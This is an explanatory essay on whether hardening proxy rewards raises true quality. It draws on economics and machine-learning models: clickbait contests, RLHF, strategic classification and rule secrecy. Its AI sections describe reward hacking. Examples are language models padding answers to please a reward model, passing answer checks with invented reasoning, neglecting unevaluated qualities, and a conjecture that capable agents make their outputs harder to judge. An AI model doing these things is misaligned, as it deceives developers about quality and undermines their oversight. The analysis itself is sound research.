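# Does making a proxy reward harder to game raise true quality?

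## What it means for a reward to be hard to game

Platforms rank content and developers train AI models using scores, because the quality they want in a video or an answer is slow and expensive to judge case by case. Such a score is a proxy reward, a measurable number that stands in for quality and determines who earns money, what gets a place in a feed or, in machine learning, what gets reinforced. Gaming is effort that raises the proxy without raising quality.

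YouTube, for example, once ranked videos partly by clicks. A creator who wanted more clicks could make a better video, which might take weeks, or write a more sensational title for the same video, which took minutes. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) uses this choice as a running example in a mathematical model of creators who compete for recommendations.

A language model in training can also score higher either by giving better answers or just by giving longer ones. Developers often train a second model, the reward model, to score answers roughly as human judges would, and then adjust the first model until its answers score well. If informative answers please the judges and also tend to be long, the reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better, a possibility that *Scaling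 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes. This requires no intent to cheat, because the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for their scores.

### Goodhart's law, noise and gaming

This problem is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In the later, broader version that most people know, a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. Keith Hoskin recast Goodhart's remark in 1996, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it a year later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sketches this history and notes that attempts to state the law mathematically are recent.

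Goodhart's law does not specify how bad a measure becomes when it is made a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the proxy too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that which version holds depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between proxy and goal. Heavy optimization tends to be harmful when very large gaps are not especially rare.

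The slogan also lumps noise together with gaming. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, list four ways in which a proxy can fail. The simplest, which they call regressional, needs only random error. If the proxy equals quality plus luck, then the top scorers are partly good and partly lucky, and their true quality will predictably fall short of their scores. High scorers are still better on average than low scorers. In the adversarial variant, by contrast, somebody with goals of their own acts on the proxy or on whatever feeds it. (Their other two variants cover extreme values at which an old relationship no longer holds, and interventions that break the causal link between proxy and goal.)

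Noise and gaming need different remedies. A video's daily clicks vary with the weather and other news, and a platform can remove most of that noise by averaging over a month. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a clickbait title, which adds clicks every day. A larger prize also makes gaming more worthwhile but doesn't increase the noise. A reward model's bias toward longer answers is harder to classify, because it begins as a statistical error and becomes gaming once training lengthens answers to raise the reward.

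### Two ways to harden a proxy

Let q be quality and g be gaming, measured in units such that one unit of quality costs 1 and adds 1 point to the score. Two numbers then describe how exposed the proxy is to gaming. The gaming cost, γ (gamma), is the cost of one unit of gaming, and the gaming sensitivity, κ (kappa), is the number of points that unit adds to the score.

score = q + κg

cost = q + γg

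In the basic example of Immorlica and colleagues, κ is 1 and γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so gaining a point always takes less effort through gaming than through quality. The same holds whenever γ is smaller than κ. Hardening means raising γ or lowering κ, and in practice it usually stops well before the two are equal.

Secrecy raises γ because creators must spend effort finding out which tricks work when a platform hides its ranking formula. If the platform publishes the formula, as Twitter did in 2023, they no longer need that effort. Lowering κ means changing the score itself. Twitter's ranking counted retweets without separating plain ones from quote retweets, in which the person sharing the post adds a comment, and a creator can easily attract quote retweets by being offensive. Giving quote retweets half the weight would roughly halve what the trick adds to a post's score. A developer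 also lowers κ by subtracting points for padding from a reward model's score. If κ is zero, the platform ranks on quality alone, which Immorlica and colleagues treat as an ideal because quality is often hard to measure cleanly from the data.

The two kinds of hardening need not have the same effect on quality, even when they reduce the return on gaming equally. Let γ be 0.1 and κ be 1, so that a unit of spending earns one point through quality or ten through gaming. Doubling γ cuts the ten to five, and so does halving κ. Now suppose a creator keeps using one unit of clickbait regardless, perhaps because her rivals do. If γ doubles, her clickbait costs 0.2 instead of 0.1, so she must either spend more in total or spend less on quality. If κ halves, her clickbait still costs 0.1 but earns half a point instead of one. An argument about one kind of hardening therefore does not automatically apply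 to the other.

### Gaming, quality and user welfare

For a platform, success can mean at least three things: less gaming, better content, or happier users. These are easy to confuse.

User welfare is what the user gains after subtracting the harm from gaming. In a simplified version of the model by Immorlica and colleagues, it equals q − g, where q is quality and g is gaming. The user refuses any video that would leave her worse off than not watching, so her tolerance limit, the most gaming she accepts at a given quality, is g = q. Suppose, for illustration, that making the reward harder to game moves a typical video from a quality of 0.9 with 0.9 of gaming to a quality of 0.6 with 0.3 of gaming. Gaming falls by two thirds and quality by a third, but welfare rises from 0 to 0.3, because the harm from the earlier video's sensationalism cancelled out the benefit of its high quality. Neither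 the amount of clickbait nor quality alone is therefore enough to measure how users' welfare changed.

The average quality of what creators make can differ from the average quality of what users consume, because creators may produce a lot of good material that nobody sees. Immorlica and colleagues measure the quality of what users consume, and count it only when the user accepts the recommendation.

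### Equilibrium, with two creators

How these quantities change depends on how people adjust. In a contest, the reward goes to whoever scores highest, so each person's best strategy depends on what the others do. Economists analyze this by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

Suppose two creators compete for one recommendation, which is worth 1 to the winner. The platform ranks them only by quality, so there is nothing to game. Each unit of quality costs 1, and both creators pay for their work whether they win or lose. The platform breaks ties with a coin toss.

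Suppose both settle on a quality of 0.5. Each wins half the time and breaks even. But either could raise quality to 0.51, win every time and make a profit of 0.49. A small increase is also profitable at any other shared level below 1. At a quality of 1, both lose money on average, and either would do better to produce nothing. Unequal levels aren't stable either. A loser who spends anything would do better to spend nothing, and the winner could then cut back and still win. Once the winner cuts back, the loser has a reason to compete again.

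So no pair of fixed choices is stable. A special case of a theorem by Immorlica and colleagues shows that it is stable for each creator to pick her quality at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Against a rival who does this, a quality of 0.3 wins 30% of the time and costs 0.3, and a quality of 0.8 wins 80% of the time and costs 0.8. Every choice in the range breaks even and anything above 1 loses money, so neither creator has a reason to change. Real creators don't literally randomize, but they have reason to be unpredictable, because a rival who could foresee a creator's effort would narrowly beat her every time. In this equilibrium, the average video has a quality of 1/2, while the average winning video, the one users see, has a quality of 2/3.

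### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Training one model against one reward model involves no rival. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer starts with a language model that can already follow questions.

First come preference data. People look at two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer.

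The developer then fits the reward model to those judgments. This is usually a language model too, adapted so that it outputs a single number for any answer. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of 2 means that about 88% of judgments should favour A.

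The third step is optimization. The language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later work, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this step.

The last ingredient, the KL penalty, operates during optimization. KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities over answers have moved from where they started, and the developer charges a price λ (lambda) for that distance:

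maximise: average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

A large λ keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one lets it move further away to increase reward. Developers want a penalty like this because the reward model is only a proxy, and Lambert warns that training can over-optimize it. The penalty is also the closest analogue here to the creator's production costs, but it applies to any movement away from the starting model, whether the answers are getting better or just longer.

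Developers now also train models against automatic checks, such as unit tests for code or a comparison with the known answer to a maths problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes these checks as proxies, even though they look much safer than a learned reward model. Its reason is that a check on the final answer gives full reward to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

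### When a reward is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a strict definition of when a proxy reward can be gamed. The definition compares policies, which are rules by which an agent chooses its actions. A proxy reward and a true reward are a hackable pair if there are two available policies where one has the higher expected proxy reward and the other has the higher expected true reward. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

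Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner cares equally about all three. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. Adding the bedroom to the proxy makes it unhackable. Cleaning the kitchen still earns no reward, but the proxy never ranks a worse result above a better one.

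Most proxies fail this test. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent may use any policy, including randomized ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. An agent can't learn anything from a constant reward. Other unhackable pairs are possible when the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies, as in the robot example.

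Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if an agent can raise the score while lowering quality, however hard that is to do. In the formula above, a score of q + κg is hackable for every κ greater than zero, whatever the gaming cost γ, because a creator can always give up a little quality and add enough clickbait to raise the score. Hardening the proxy makes this trade less favorable to agents, but the proxy remains hackable unless κ is reduced to zero.

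Making a proxy harder, but not impossible, to game may raise quality once the people or models it scores have adjusted, because they may shift effort from gaming to quality. However, Immorlica and colleagues prove that in a particular contest between creators, the quality users consume can fall as γ rises. The economists Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, study how the amount of gaming changes, and find that this depends on whether scores set prices, such as wages, or fill a fixed number of places by rank.

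## Why a harder-to-game reward should raise quality

People paid by a score spend each additional hour on whatever adds most to their pay. If a trick no longer earns them much, they should shift some of the hours they spent on it to quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave this reasoning its standard form in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which models an employer (the principal) and a worker (the agent) who has several tasks.

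Holmstrom and Milgrom open with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills on the test. The model allows for both effects, because performance pay motivates effort and also directs it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who passed her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. Locking up the answers would stop that kind of cheating, but it wouldn't bring back creative writing, which the test never measured.

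In the model, the worker puts more effort into each task until the extra pay no longer justifies it. When tasks compete for the same time, the employer can encourage one by paying more for it or by reducing the rewards for the others. Making a proxy harder to game does the latter, because it reduces the return on gaming and leaves the pay for quality unchanged.

### One agent paid by the point

A small example shows when this works. It applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's condition to invented numbers. A creator earns b for each point of a score q + g, and nobody competes with her. Her costs are:

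cost = q²/2 + γg²/2 + s·q·g

The squares mean that each further unit of quality or gaming has a higher cost than the last. With the straight-line costs used earlier, a lone creator would put everything into whichever activity had the lower cost per point. γ still sets the cost of gaming relative to quality.

The new term, s, describes how each activity affects the cost of the other. If s is positive, they are substitutes, as when an evening spent testing thumbnails leaves the creator with less time and energy for editing. If s is negative, they are complements, and doing more of one makes the other easier. For instance, studying which titles attract clicks might also teach her what her audience wants to learn about. If s is zero, neither affects the cost of the other.

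She stops adding quality when one more unit would cost exactly b, and likewise for gaming:

b = q + s·g

b = γg + s·q

Solving the two equations together gives:

q = b(γ − s)/(γ − s²)

g = b(1 − s)/(γ − s²)

With b = 1, her choices are as follows.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 (substitutes) | q = 0.67, g = 0.67 | q = 0.86, g = 0.29 | q = 0.93, g = 0.13 |
| s = 0 (independent) | q = 1.00, g = 1.00 | q = 1.00, g = 0.50 | q = 1.00, g = 0.25 |
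| s = −0.5 (complements) | q = 2.00, g = 2.00 | q = 1.43, g = 0.86 | q = 1.20, g = 0.40 |

Gaming falls in every row, but quality rises only when the activities are substitutes. Even then the gains shrink quickly, with the first doubling of γ adding 0.19 to quality and the second adding 0.08, and quality can't exceed 1 however hard gaming becomes. When the activities are independent, quality stays the same and the creator does less in total. When they are complements, quality falls because gaming had made quality easier to produce.

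The argument for making a proxy harder to game therefore requires s to be positive, which is a reasonable default assumption for anyone with limited hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom spend most of their paper on an extreme case, in which the worker's cost depends only on total effort, so an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on another.

Lowering the gaming sensitivity κ, the number of points a unit of gaming earns, also raises quality, but by a different amount. For the creator with s = 0.5 and γ = 1, doubling γ raises quality from 0.67 to 0.86. Halving κ instead raises it to 1 and ends her gaming, because a first unit of gaming would earn her half a point, no more than it would add to the cost of her quality work.

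The table also holds b fixed, which understates the case for hardening. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when a worker can manipulate the performance measure by wasting effort, the employer should weigh that waste against the real work that pay motivates. A measure that is harder to manipulate makes stronger incentives worthwhile. Suppose a unit of quality is worth 1 to the employer, who sets b to maximize the value of quality minus the cost of all the worker's effort. With s = 0, the best b rises from 0.5 to 0.67 to 0.8 as γ goes from 1 to 2 to 4, and quality rises by the same amounts. With s = 0.5, quality rises from 0.33 to 0.64 to 0.82. With s = −0.5, it goes from 1.00 to 0.89 to 0.90, so most of the loss in the table disappears.

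If a measure is bad enough, an employer may do best not to base pay on it at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a home-remodelling job where the owner can measure the contractor's timeliness but not his care and attention. If the job is worthless without that care, the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. They assume that people enjoy work up to a point and so do some of it without a bonus.

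### When honest effort can win at all

In the table, the creator always does some gaming and some quality work, so making the reward harder to game changes the mix gradually. If she can swap gaming for quality at a constant rate, the mix changes all at once.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) describe a student with a fixed amount of effort and a teacher who sees only a test mark and a homework mark. Studying raises both marks. Cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. In their example, an hour of study adds 2 to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 to one of them.

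Cheating or copying raises a single mark faster than studying does. But to match the effect of one hour of study on both marks, the student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. The teacher can therefore make studying the student's best choice by counting both marks. If marks rise in proportion to effort, this works for any weight on the test between one third and two thirds. Outside that range, the student does better by cheating or copying.

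We can vary Kleinberg and Raghavan's example by changing how much an hour of cheating adds to the test score and an hour of copying adds to the homework score. If each adds 5, the student can match an hour of study with 48 minutes of cheating and copying, and no grading scheme can make the student study. If each adds 4, only equal weights on the test and homework can. If each adds 2.5, any test weight from 20% to 80% can. Hardening the scores therefore first makes it possible to get the student to study, then widens the range of weights that will do it.

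Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this. A scoring rule is monotone if better marks never lead to a worse result. If people can replace honest effort with other effort that takes less time and leaves every mark at least as high, no monotone rule will get them to make the honest effort. If they can't, a weighted sum of the marks is enough, so a more complex monotone rule has no advantage.

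With a single score and constant costs, quality can rise above zero only if γ is at least κ. If κ is 1, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.5 makes gaming five times as hard but leaves quality at zero. This is a serious problem for the view that hardening a reward raises quality, because hardening in practice usually stops well before γ reaches κ. Adding a second measure may help more. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that a review site could rank restaurants by both reviews and visits. A restaurant can buy fake reviews or pay people to check in, but better food improves both measures.

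They also warn against a rule whose outcome nobody's behaviour can affect. For example, ranking creators by the age of their accounts would eliminate most gaming, but it would also remove any reason to make better videos.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the student always wants a higher grade. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead considers people who only need a good chance of passing and may not fully understand the rule. In a one-off test with a pass mark, anyone who can reach the mark by either improving or gaming chooses whichever takes less effort, so people improve only if γ is at least 1.

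Repeated tests lower that bar. In Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, a person moves up or down a ladder of tests, with a larger reward at each level. Honest effort builds skill, and part of that skill lasts until the next test. Gaming raises one result and then has to be bought again. Let d be the weight the person gives to the next period relative to this one, and ρ (rho) the share of skill that lasts. A unit of skill bought today costs 1 but saves buying ρ units next time, a saving worth dρ today. Its real cost is therefore 1 − dρ, and Huang and colleagues prove:

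no honest effort if γ < 1 − dρ

With d = 0.8 and ρ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.28, so someone who keeps most of what she learns may choose to learn even when cheating takes a third as much effort as learning.

Huang and colleagues checked this with simulations that varied the difficulty of gaming. At each difficulty, an algorithm searched for the most demanding series of pass marks that people would still meet honestly. Below 0.28 it found none. Just above 0.28, the highest skill level it could sustain became positive and began to rise. That level then fluctuated as difficulty increased, which they attributed to the algorithm choosing each pass mark without regard to later ones. In a separate test with five levels, the upper pass marks rose with the difficulty of gaming and then levelled off, because skill decay had replaced gaming as the limit.

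Another of their simulations takes people's starting positions from FICO credit scores and assumes everything else. The designer chooses the pass marks, the number of levels and the size of the rewards. The designer's utility depends on accurate decisions, people's real skill and the cost of the rewards. The threshold is 0.36. When improvement was easy, cutting γ from 0.88 to 0.5 only lowered the designer's utility from 630 to 629. When improvement was hard, cutting γ from 0.8 to 0.27 lowered it from 630 to 108, and people gamed instead of improving. Most of the benefit of hardening in this model comes from crossing the threshold, at least for a designer who can readjust the other settings.

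Designers can misjudge how hard their tests are to game. In the simulation, a designer who overestimated the difficulty of gaming by 30% lost 12% of the utility, even though nobody gamed the test. When the designer overestimated how much skill lasts by only 10%, everyone gamed the test and the loss was 82%.

Gaming can also help quality in this model, because Huang and colleagues assume that promotion can build skill, as when a student with high marks gets more of the teacher's attention. In one run where this effect was strong, a person gamed her way to the top by the fourth period, gained skill from being there, and in the ninth made a single honest effort that kept her at the top for good. Her gaming had made honest effort easier later, much as a negative s does in the one-agent example. But her gaming cost was only 0.365 per unit, barely above the threshold of 0.36. Huang and colleagues'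 theorem implies that at a gaming cost of about 0.48 or more, the same pass marks would have led her to the top through honest effort alone.

### What the evaluation leaves out

Blocking one way to game an evaluation doesn't make it measure everything that matters. The freed effort goes to whatever else earns points, so a teacher who can no longer give students the answers may drill them instead. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply this part of Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI models. They claim that any optimized AI agent, however it is trained, will put too little effort into the qualities its evaluation leaves out.

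They start from five axioms:

- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation captures fewer dimensions than quality has.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent's resources are finite.
- Combining tools creates new dimensions of quality, such as whether the output of one tool suits the next.

The proof about neglected qualities uses the first four, plus a formula for how much weight the agent gives to each quality. Let w be what a quality is worth to the developer, r its weight in the evaluation, and a the evaluation's influence on the agent, between 0 and 1:

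weight on an evaluated quality = a·r + (1 − a)·w

weight on an omitted quality = (1 − a)·w

Suppose there are two qualities, each worth 1, and the evaluation covers one of them with r = 1 and a = 0.5. The agent gives that quality a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5. If output grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the evaluated quality, though an even split would maximize total quality. Total quality is about 5% below that maximum.

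The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion is nearly assumed. The formula already gives omitted qualities less weight, and Wang and Huang introduce it as a separate "behavioral regularity assumption", not as one of the five axioms. Once the agent has a fixed budget and each kind of effort improves only one quality, it follows almost immediately that the agent will neglect the omitted qualities.

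The axioms alone don't imply this result, which also requires an evaluation that ignores some qualities completely. A single score that adds up every quality with the right weights has only one dimension, so it meets the finite-evaluation axiom, yet an agent that maximized it would divide its effort perfectly. Assuming that some qualities are ignored is often realistic, but it is a stronger condition than finiteness.

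The assumption that each kind of effort improves only one quality also matters. In Wang and Huang's example, reasoning effort makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. An evaluation that rewards only accuracy could then produce more coherence than the developer would have chosen, and less of something else. They write that such overlaps weaken the distortion without removing it, but they don't prove this. Kleinberg and Raghavan's example of a student whose studying raises two marks at once shows how much can depend on overlap.

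Wang and Huang use the fifth axiom to argue that reward hacking gets worse without limit as agents gain tools. If every pair of tools adds a dimension, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 20 give at least 210, so an evaluation budget that grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools covers a shrinking share of them. But their proof doesn't establish that distortion grows as coverage falls, which their argument also requires. Suppose the example above had 100 equally valuable qualities instead of two, with still only one evaluated. The agent's effort on each omitted quality would be about 3% below the ideal instead of 60%, because the evaluated quality can absorb only so much effort.

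It is still reasonable to warn that an agent that responds to its evaluation will tend to neglect what the evaluation ignores. Covering more qualities helps if the weights are about right. Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would put effort into making its outputs harder to judge, in which case improving the evaluation could be self-defeating. They analyze that case only partly.

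### Keeping the rule secret

A platform can also make gaming harder by hiding how it scores people. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict which parts the exam would cover. *U.S. News*, by contrast, published the exact weights behind its ranking of law schools. Some schools responded by admitting fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, or by creating jobs for their graduates to raise employment figures.

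In the model of Ederer and colleagues, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier for him. The employer doesn't know, and wants effort on both. Gaming here means concentrating on the easier task, so the worker's effort is unbalanced rather than useless. With transparent pay that is linear in performance, the employer can't get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. So the employer chooses at random which task pays the higher rate, and the worker doesn't learn the outcome until he has done the work.

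Suppose one of two tasks will pay 3 per hour and the other 1, with equal odds of either being the better paid. A worker who spends ten hours on one task earns either 30 or 10. If he splits his time evenly, he earns 20 for certain. The average is the same, so a worker who dislikes risk will split his time unless one task is much easier. A worker indifferent to risk will do only the easier one. RLHF maximizes average reward, so uncertainty about which reward model will apply doesn't by itself lead the trained model to hedge.

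Secrecy exposes workers to risk, and those who dislike risk want compensation for bearing it. For any random scheme of this kind, some transparent contract gets the same total effort with less risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent contract is better overall when the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier for him, when he cares too little about risk to work on both, or when the employer has little need for balance between the tasks. Secrecy is better than every transparent scheme they consider when the worker's preference between the tasks is slight, or when he is very averse to risk and the measurements are precise. It is also better when random errors in measuring the two tasks are small or rise and fall together. They prove these advantages only for extreme values, such as a preference close to zero.

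Rules are also hard to keep secret in practice. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that people can learn about a rule by watching the decisions it produces, and that secrecy favours insiders who already know how the system works. Gaming the rule then stays hard for newcomers but gets easier for people with contacts or money for experiments.

Secrecy can also discourage honest effort, because creators who don't know what the platform values can't be sure that better work will be rewarded. In the one-agent example with s = 0.5, if hiding the formula doubles γ from 1 to 2, quality rises from 0.67 to 0.86 as long as the creator still expects the full reward for every point. If her uncertainty lowers the reward she expects by more than about 22%, quality falls below 0.67.

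Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat the public as the principal, and the company or agency that runs a decision system as an agent with interests of its own. Such an agent may cite gaming as a reason for secrecy when the real reason is that its proxy is biased or poor. The paper describes a CV-screening system at Amazon that systematically disadvantaged women. Disclosure can expose such faults, and the paper cites research in which publishing a rule makes its predictions more accurate despite the gaming that follows.

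Cofone and Strandburg conclude that secrecy is justified in far fewer cases than people usually assume. Outsiders can use error rates, for example, to judge how well a system works, but not to learn how to trick it. If the errors fall much more heavily on one group, or run mostly in one direction, Cofone and Strandburg would have the law presume that the operator must disclose more, unless it can justify the pattern. Operators could also disclose different information to different audiences. A video platform might tell creators which qualities it rewards and show auditors the exact weights, but keep secret the signals it uses to catch fake clicks.

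## How a harder-to-game ranking can lower quality when creators compete

When creators compete for a recommendation, making clickbait harder to produce can lower the quality of what people watch. Immorlica and colleagues prove this in a model where users tolerate clickbait only in videos good enough to make up for it. Creators therefore supply clickbait and quality together, so when clickbait becomes harder to produce, so does the whole video.

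In a paper at the 2024 Web Conference, Immorlica and colleagues wrote that making a metric harder to game "can reduce content quality". They proved that if all users tolerate clickbait equally, quality always falls as gaming gets harder, as long as gaming still takes less effort than producing quality.

### The game

Each creator chooses the quality q and the clickbait g of one video without knowing what the others will do. A user then arrives, and the platform recommends the video with the highest engagement score among those the user would accept. The creator of that video receives 1 and the others receive nothing, but all of them have already paid their production costs.

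user's utility = q − g/t + α

engagement = q + g

creator's cost = q + γg, with γ at least 0 and below 1

creator's payoff = chance of winning the recommendation and being watched − cost

The number α (alpha) is what the user gets from a video with no effort and no clickbait in it, compared with not watching. If α is 0.5, she would watch even an effortless video and could put up with some clickbait in it. If α is −0.5, she refuses any video with a quality below 0.5. The number t is her tolerance. At t = 1 one unit of clickbait cancels one unit of quality, and at t = 2 it takes two units. Her tolerance limit is therefore:

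g = t(q + α)

The gaming sensitivity κ stays at 1 throughout, so hardening here means raising γ.

The same equations can describe other platforms. On Twitter, g could be how offensive a post is, and t how much offence the reader tolerates. On TikTok, a creator can increase watch time by adding substance or by adding "moreish" material that keeps people watching after they stop enjoying it. The main results carry over to this version after a change of units.

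Immorlica and colleagues prove that the game always has an equilibrium in which every creator randomizes in the same way. When all users are alike and gaming takes some effort, there is only one such equilibrium. Other equilibria can exist in which creators behave differently. With three creators, for example, one can produce nothing while the other two compete with each other. The quality and welfare results below are for the equilibrium in which all creators randomize in the same way.

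### Why creators game up to the limit

Suppose t is 1, α is 0 and γ is 0.5, and a creator wants an engagement score of 1. Using quality alone would cost her 1. Using 0.8 of quality and 0.2 of clickbait would cost 0.9, and using 0.5 of each would cost 0.75. Using 0.2 of quality and 0.8 of clickbait would cost only 0.6, but the user would refuse the video. The lowest-cost video the user would accept is therefore the one with equal amounts of each, which is exactly at the tolerance limit.

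The same is true if γ is 0.9. An even split costs 0.95, which is still less than the cost of 1 for quality alone. As long as a point of engagement costs less through clickbait than through quality, creators use as much clickbait as the user will accept, and they have to make a better video to use more.

Quality and clickbait therefore rise together. In Theorem 3, Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users are alike and gaming has a cost, then in any equilibrium a video with more clickbait than another has at least as much quality. The two are complements, as they were for the lone creator with a negative s, but for a different reason. Clickbait made quality cheaper for her to produce, whereas here the production costs are separate and the two are linked because users tolerate more clickbait only when quality is higher.

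If users differ in tolerance, each tolerance level has its own limit. A creator aims at one kind of user and makes the cheapest video that this user will accept, or produces nothing. Among videos aimed at the same kind of user, those with more clickbait still have at least as much quality. This need not hold across all videos, because a mediocre video for tolerant users can contain more clickbait than an excellent one for users who hate it.

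### Why quality falls as clickbait gets more expensive

Take two creators, with t = 1 and α = 0. Every video they make has equal amounts of quality and clickbait, so a video of quality q costs:

q + γq = (1 + γ)q

As in the contest without clickbait, the creators randomize so that every choice in their range breaks even. A video's chance of winning must then equal its cost, so each creator picks her quality uniformly at random between 0 and 1/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.5, the top of that range is 0.67. A video of quality 0.4 costs 0.6 and wins 60% of the time, because 0.4 is 60% of the way to the top.

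The winning video is the better of two such draws, which on average lies two thirds of the way up the range. For any tolerance t, and with α still at 0, this gives:

winner's expected quality = 2 / (3(1 + γt))

With t = 1, the winner's quality averages 0.67 when clickbait is free, 0.44 when γ is 0.5, and close to 0.33 when γ is almost 1. Immorlica and colleagues don't give this formula or these figures, but both follow from the equilibrium distribution that they derive. For P creators and any α above −1, that distribution is:

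chance that a creator's quality is at most q = [min(1, q + γt(q + α))]^(1/(P − 1))

This applies to every q at or above the user's minimum, which is −α if α is negative and 0 otherwise. Setting P to 2 and α to 0 gives the even spread used above.

Quality falls because creators shift spending from quality to clickbait as γ rises. Competition for a prize of 1 leads each creator to spend 0.5 on average, whatever γ is. When clickbait is free, all of that goes into quality. At γ = 0.5, a third goes into clickbait, and the share approaches a half as γ approaches 1. The extra spending on clickbait gives neither creator an advantage because her rival does the same, but neither can stop because raising her score through quality alone would cost more per point.

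The usual argument for hardening assumes that people switch from gaming to quality when gaming gets harder. Here creators have no reason to switch while γ is below 1, because clickbait still takes less effort per point than quality and the user's tolerance still fixes the ratio of the two. A higher γ therefore makes the whole video harder to produce. If γ rose above 1, creators would drop clickbait altogether and the winner's quality would return to 0.67, so the damage in this example comes from hardening that stops short of that point.

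The loss of quality also depends on how much clickbait the user tolerates. If she tolerates five units for each unit of quality, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 cuts the winner's quality from 0.67 to 0.19. If she tolerates only a fifth of a unit, it falls to 0.61. The number of creators matters less. When t is 1 and there are ten creators instead of two, the winner's quality falls from 0.53 to 0.35, again a loss of one third.

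In Theorem 4, Immorlica and colleagues prove the general version: when all users are alike, the average quality they consume falls strictly as γ rises, for any number of creators and any α above −1. They don't mention one small exception. If t is 5 and α is 1, their formula gives a quality of zero at γ = 0.2, so quality can't fall any further as γ rises beyond that.

In the example with α = 0, none of this makes the user worse off. Her welfare is 0 at every value of γ, because creators always push her to the point where she is barely willing to watch. When quality falls by one unit, clickbait also falls by one unit, which offsets the loss.

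### A user who would watch anyway

If α is 1, the user would watch a video with no quality at all as long as it contained no more than one unit of clickbait. This allowance changes the result. With t still at 1, the cheapest acceptable video with clickbait g costs:

cost = γg, if g is at most 1

cost = γg + (g − 1), if g is more than 1

When γ is 0, the first unit of clickbait is free, so every creator uses it. They then compete on quality as before, so the winner's quality averages 0.67. The user's welfare is 0 because the clickbait offsets everything she would have gained.

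At γ = 0.5 that first unit costs 0.5. In equilibrium, the amount x that a creator spends is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so half of all videos cost less than 0.5 and contain no quality whatsoever. If x is above 0.5, the video's quality is (x − 0.5)/1.5. The creator who spends more wins, which makes the winner's spending higher on average, with a density of 2x. The winner's average quality is therefore:

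∫ from 0.5 to 1 of 2x(x − 0.5)/1.5 dx = 5/36 ≈ 0.14

The user gains something only when the winner spent less than 0.5. Such a video has 2x units of clickbait, which leaves her with 1 − 2x:

∫ from 0 to 0.5 of 2x(1 − 2x) dx = 1/12 ≈ 0.08

The same calculation gives the averages below for the winning video at other gaming costs. Like the two integrals, they come from the equilibrium distribution and do not appear in the paper.

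| γ | Quality (α = 0) | Quality (α = 1) | Clickbait (α = 1) | User welfare (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| close to 1 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

When α is 1, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 cuts clickbait by more than a third and quality by almost four fifths, but the user is slightly better off. She gains because some creators now use less clickbait than her limit allows, which none did when γ was 0.

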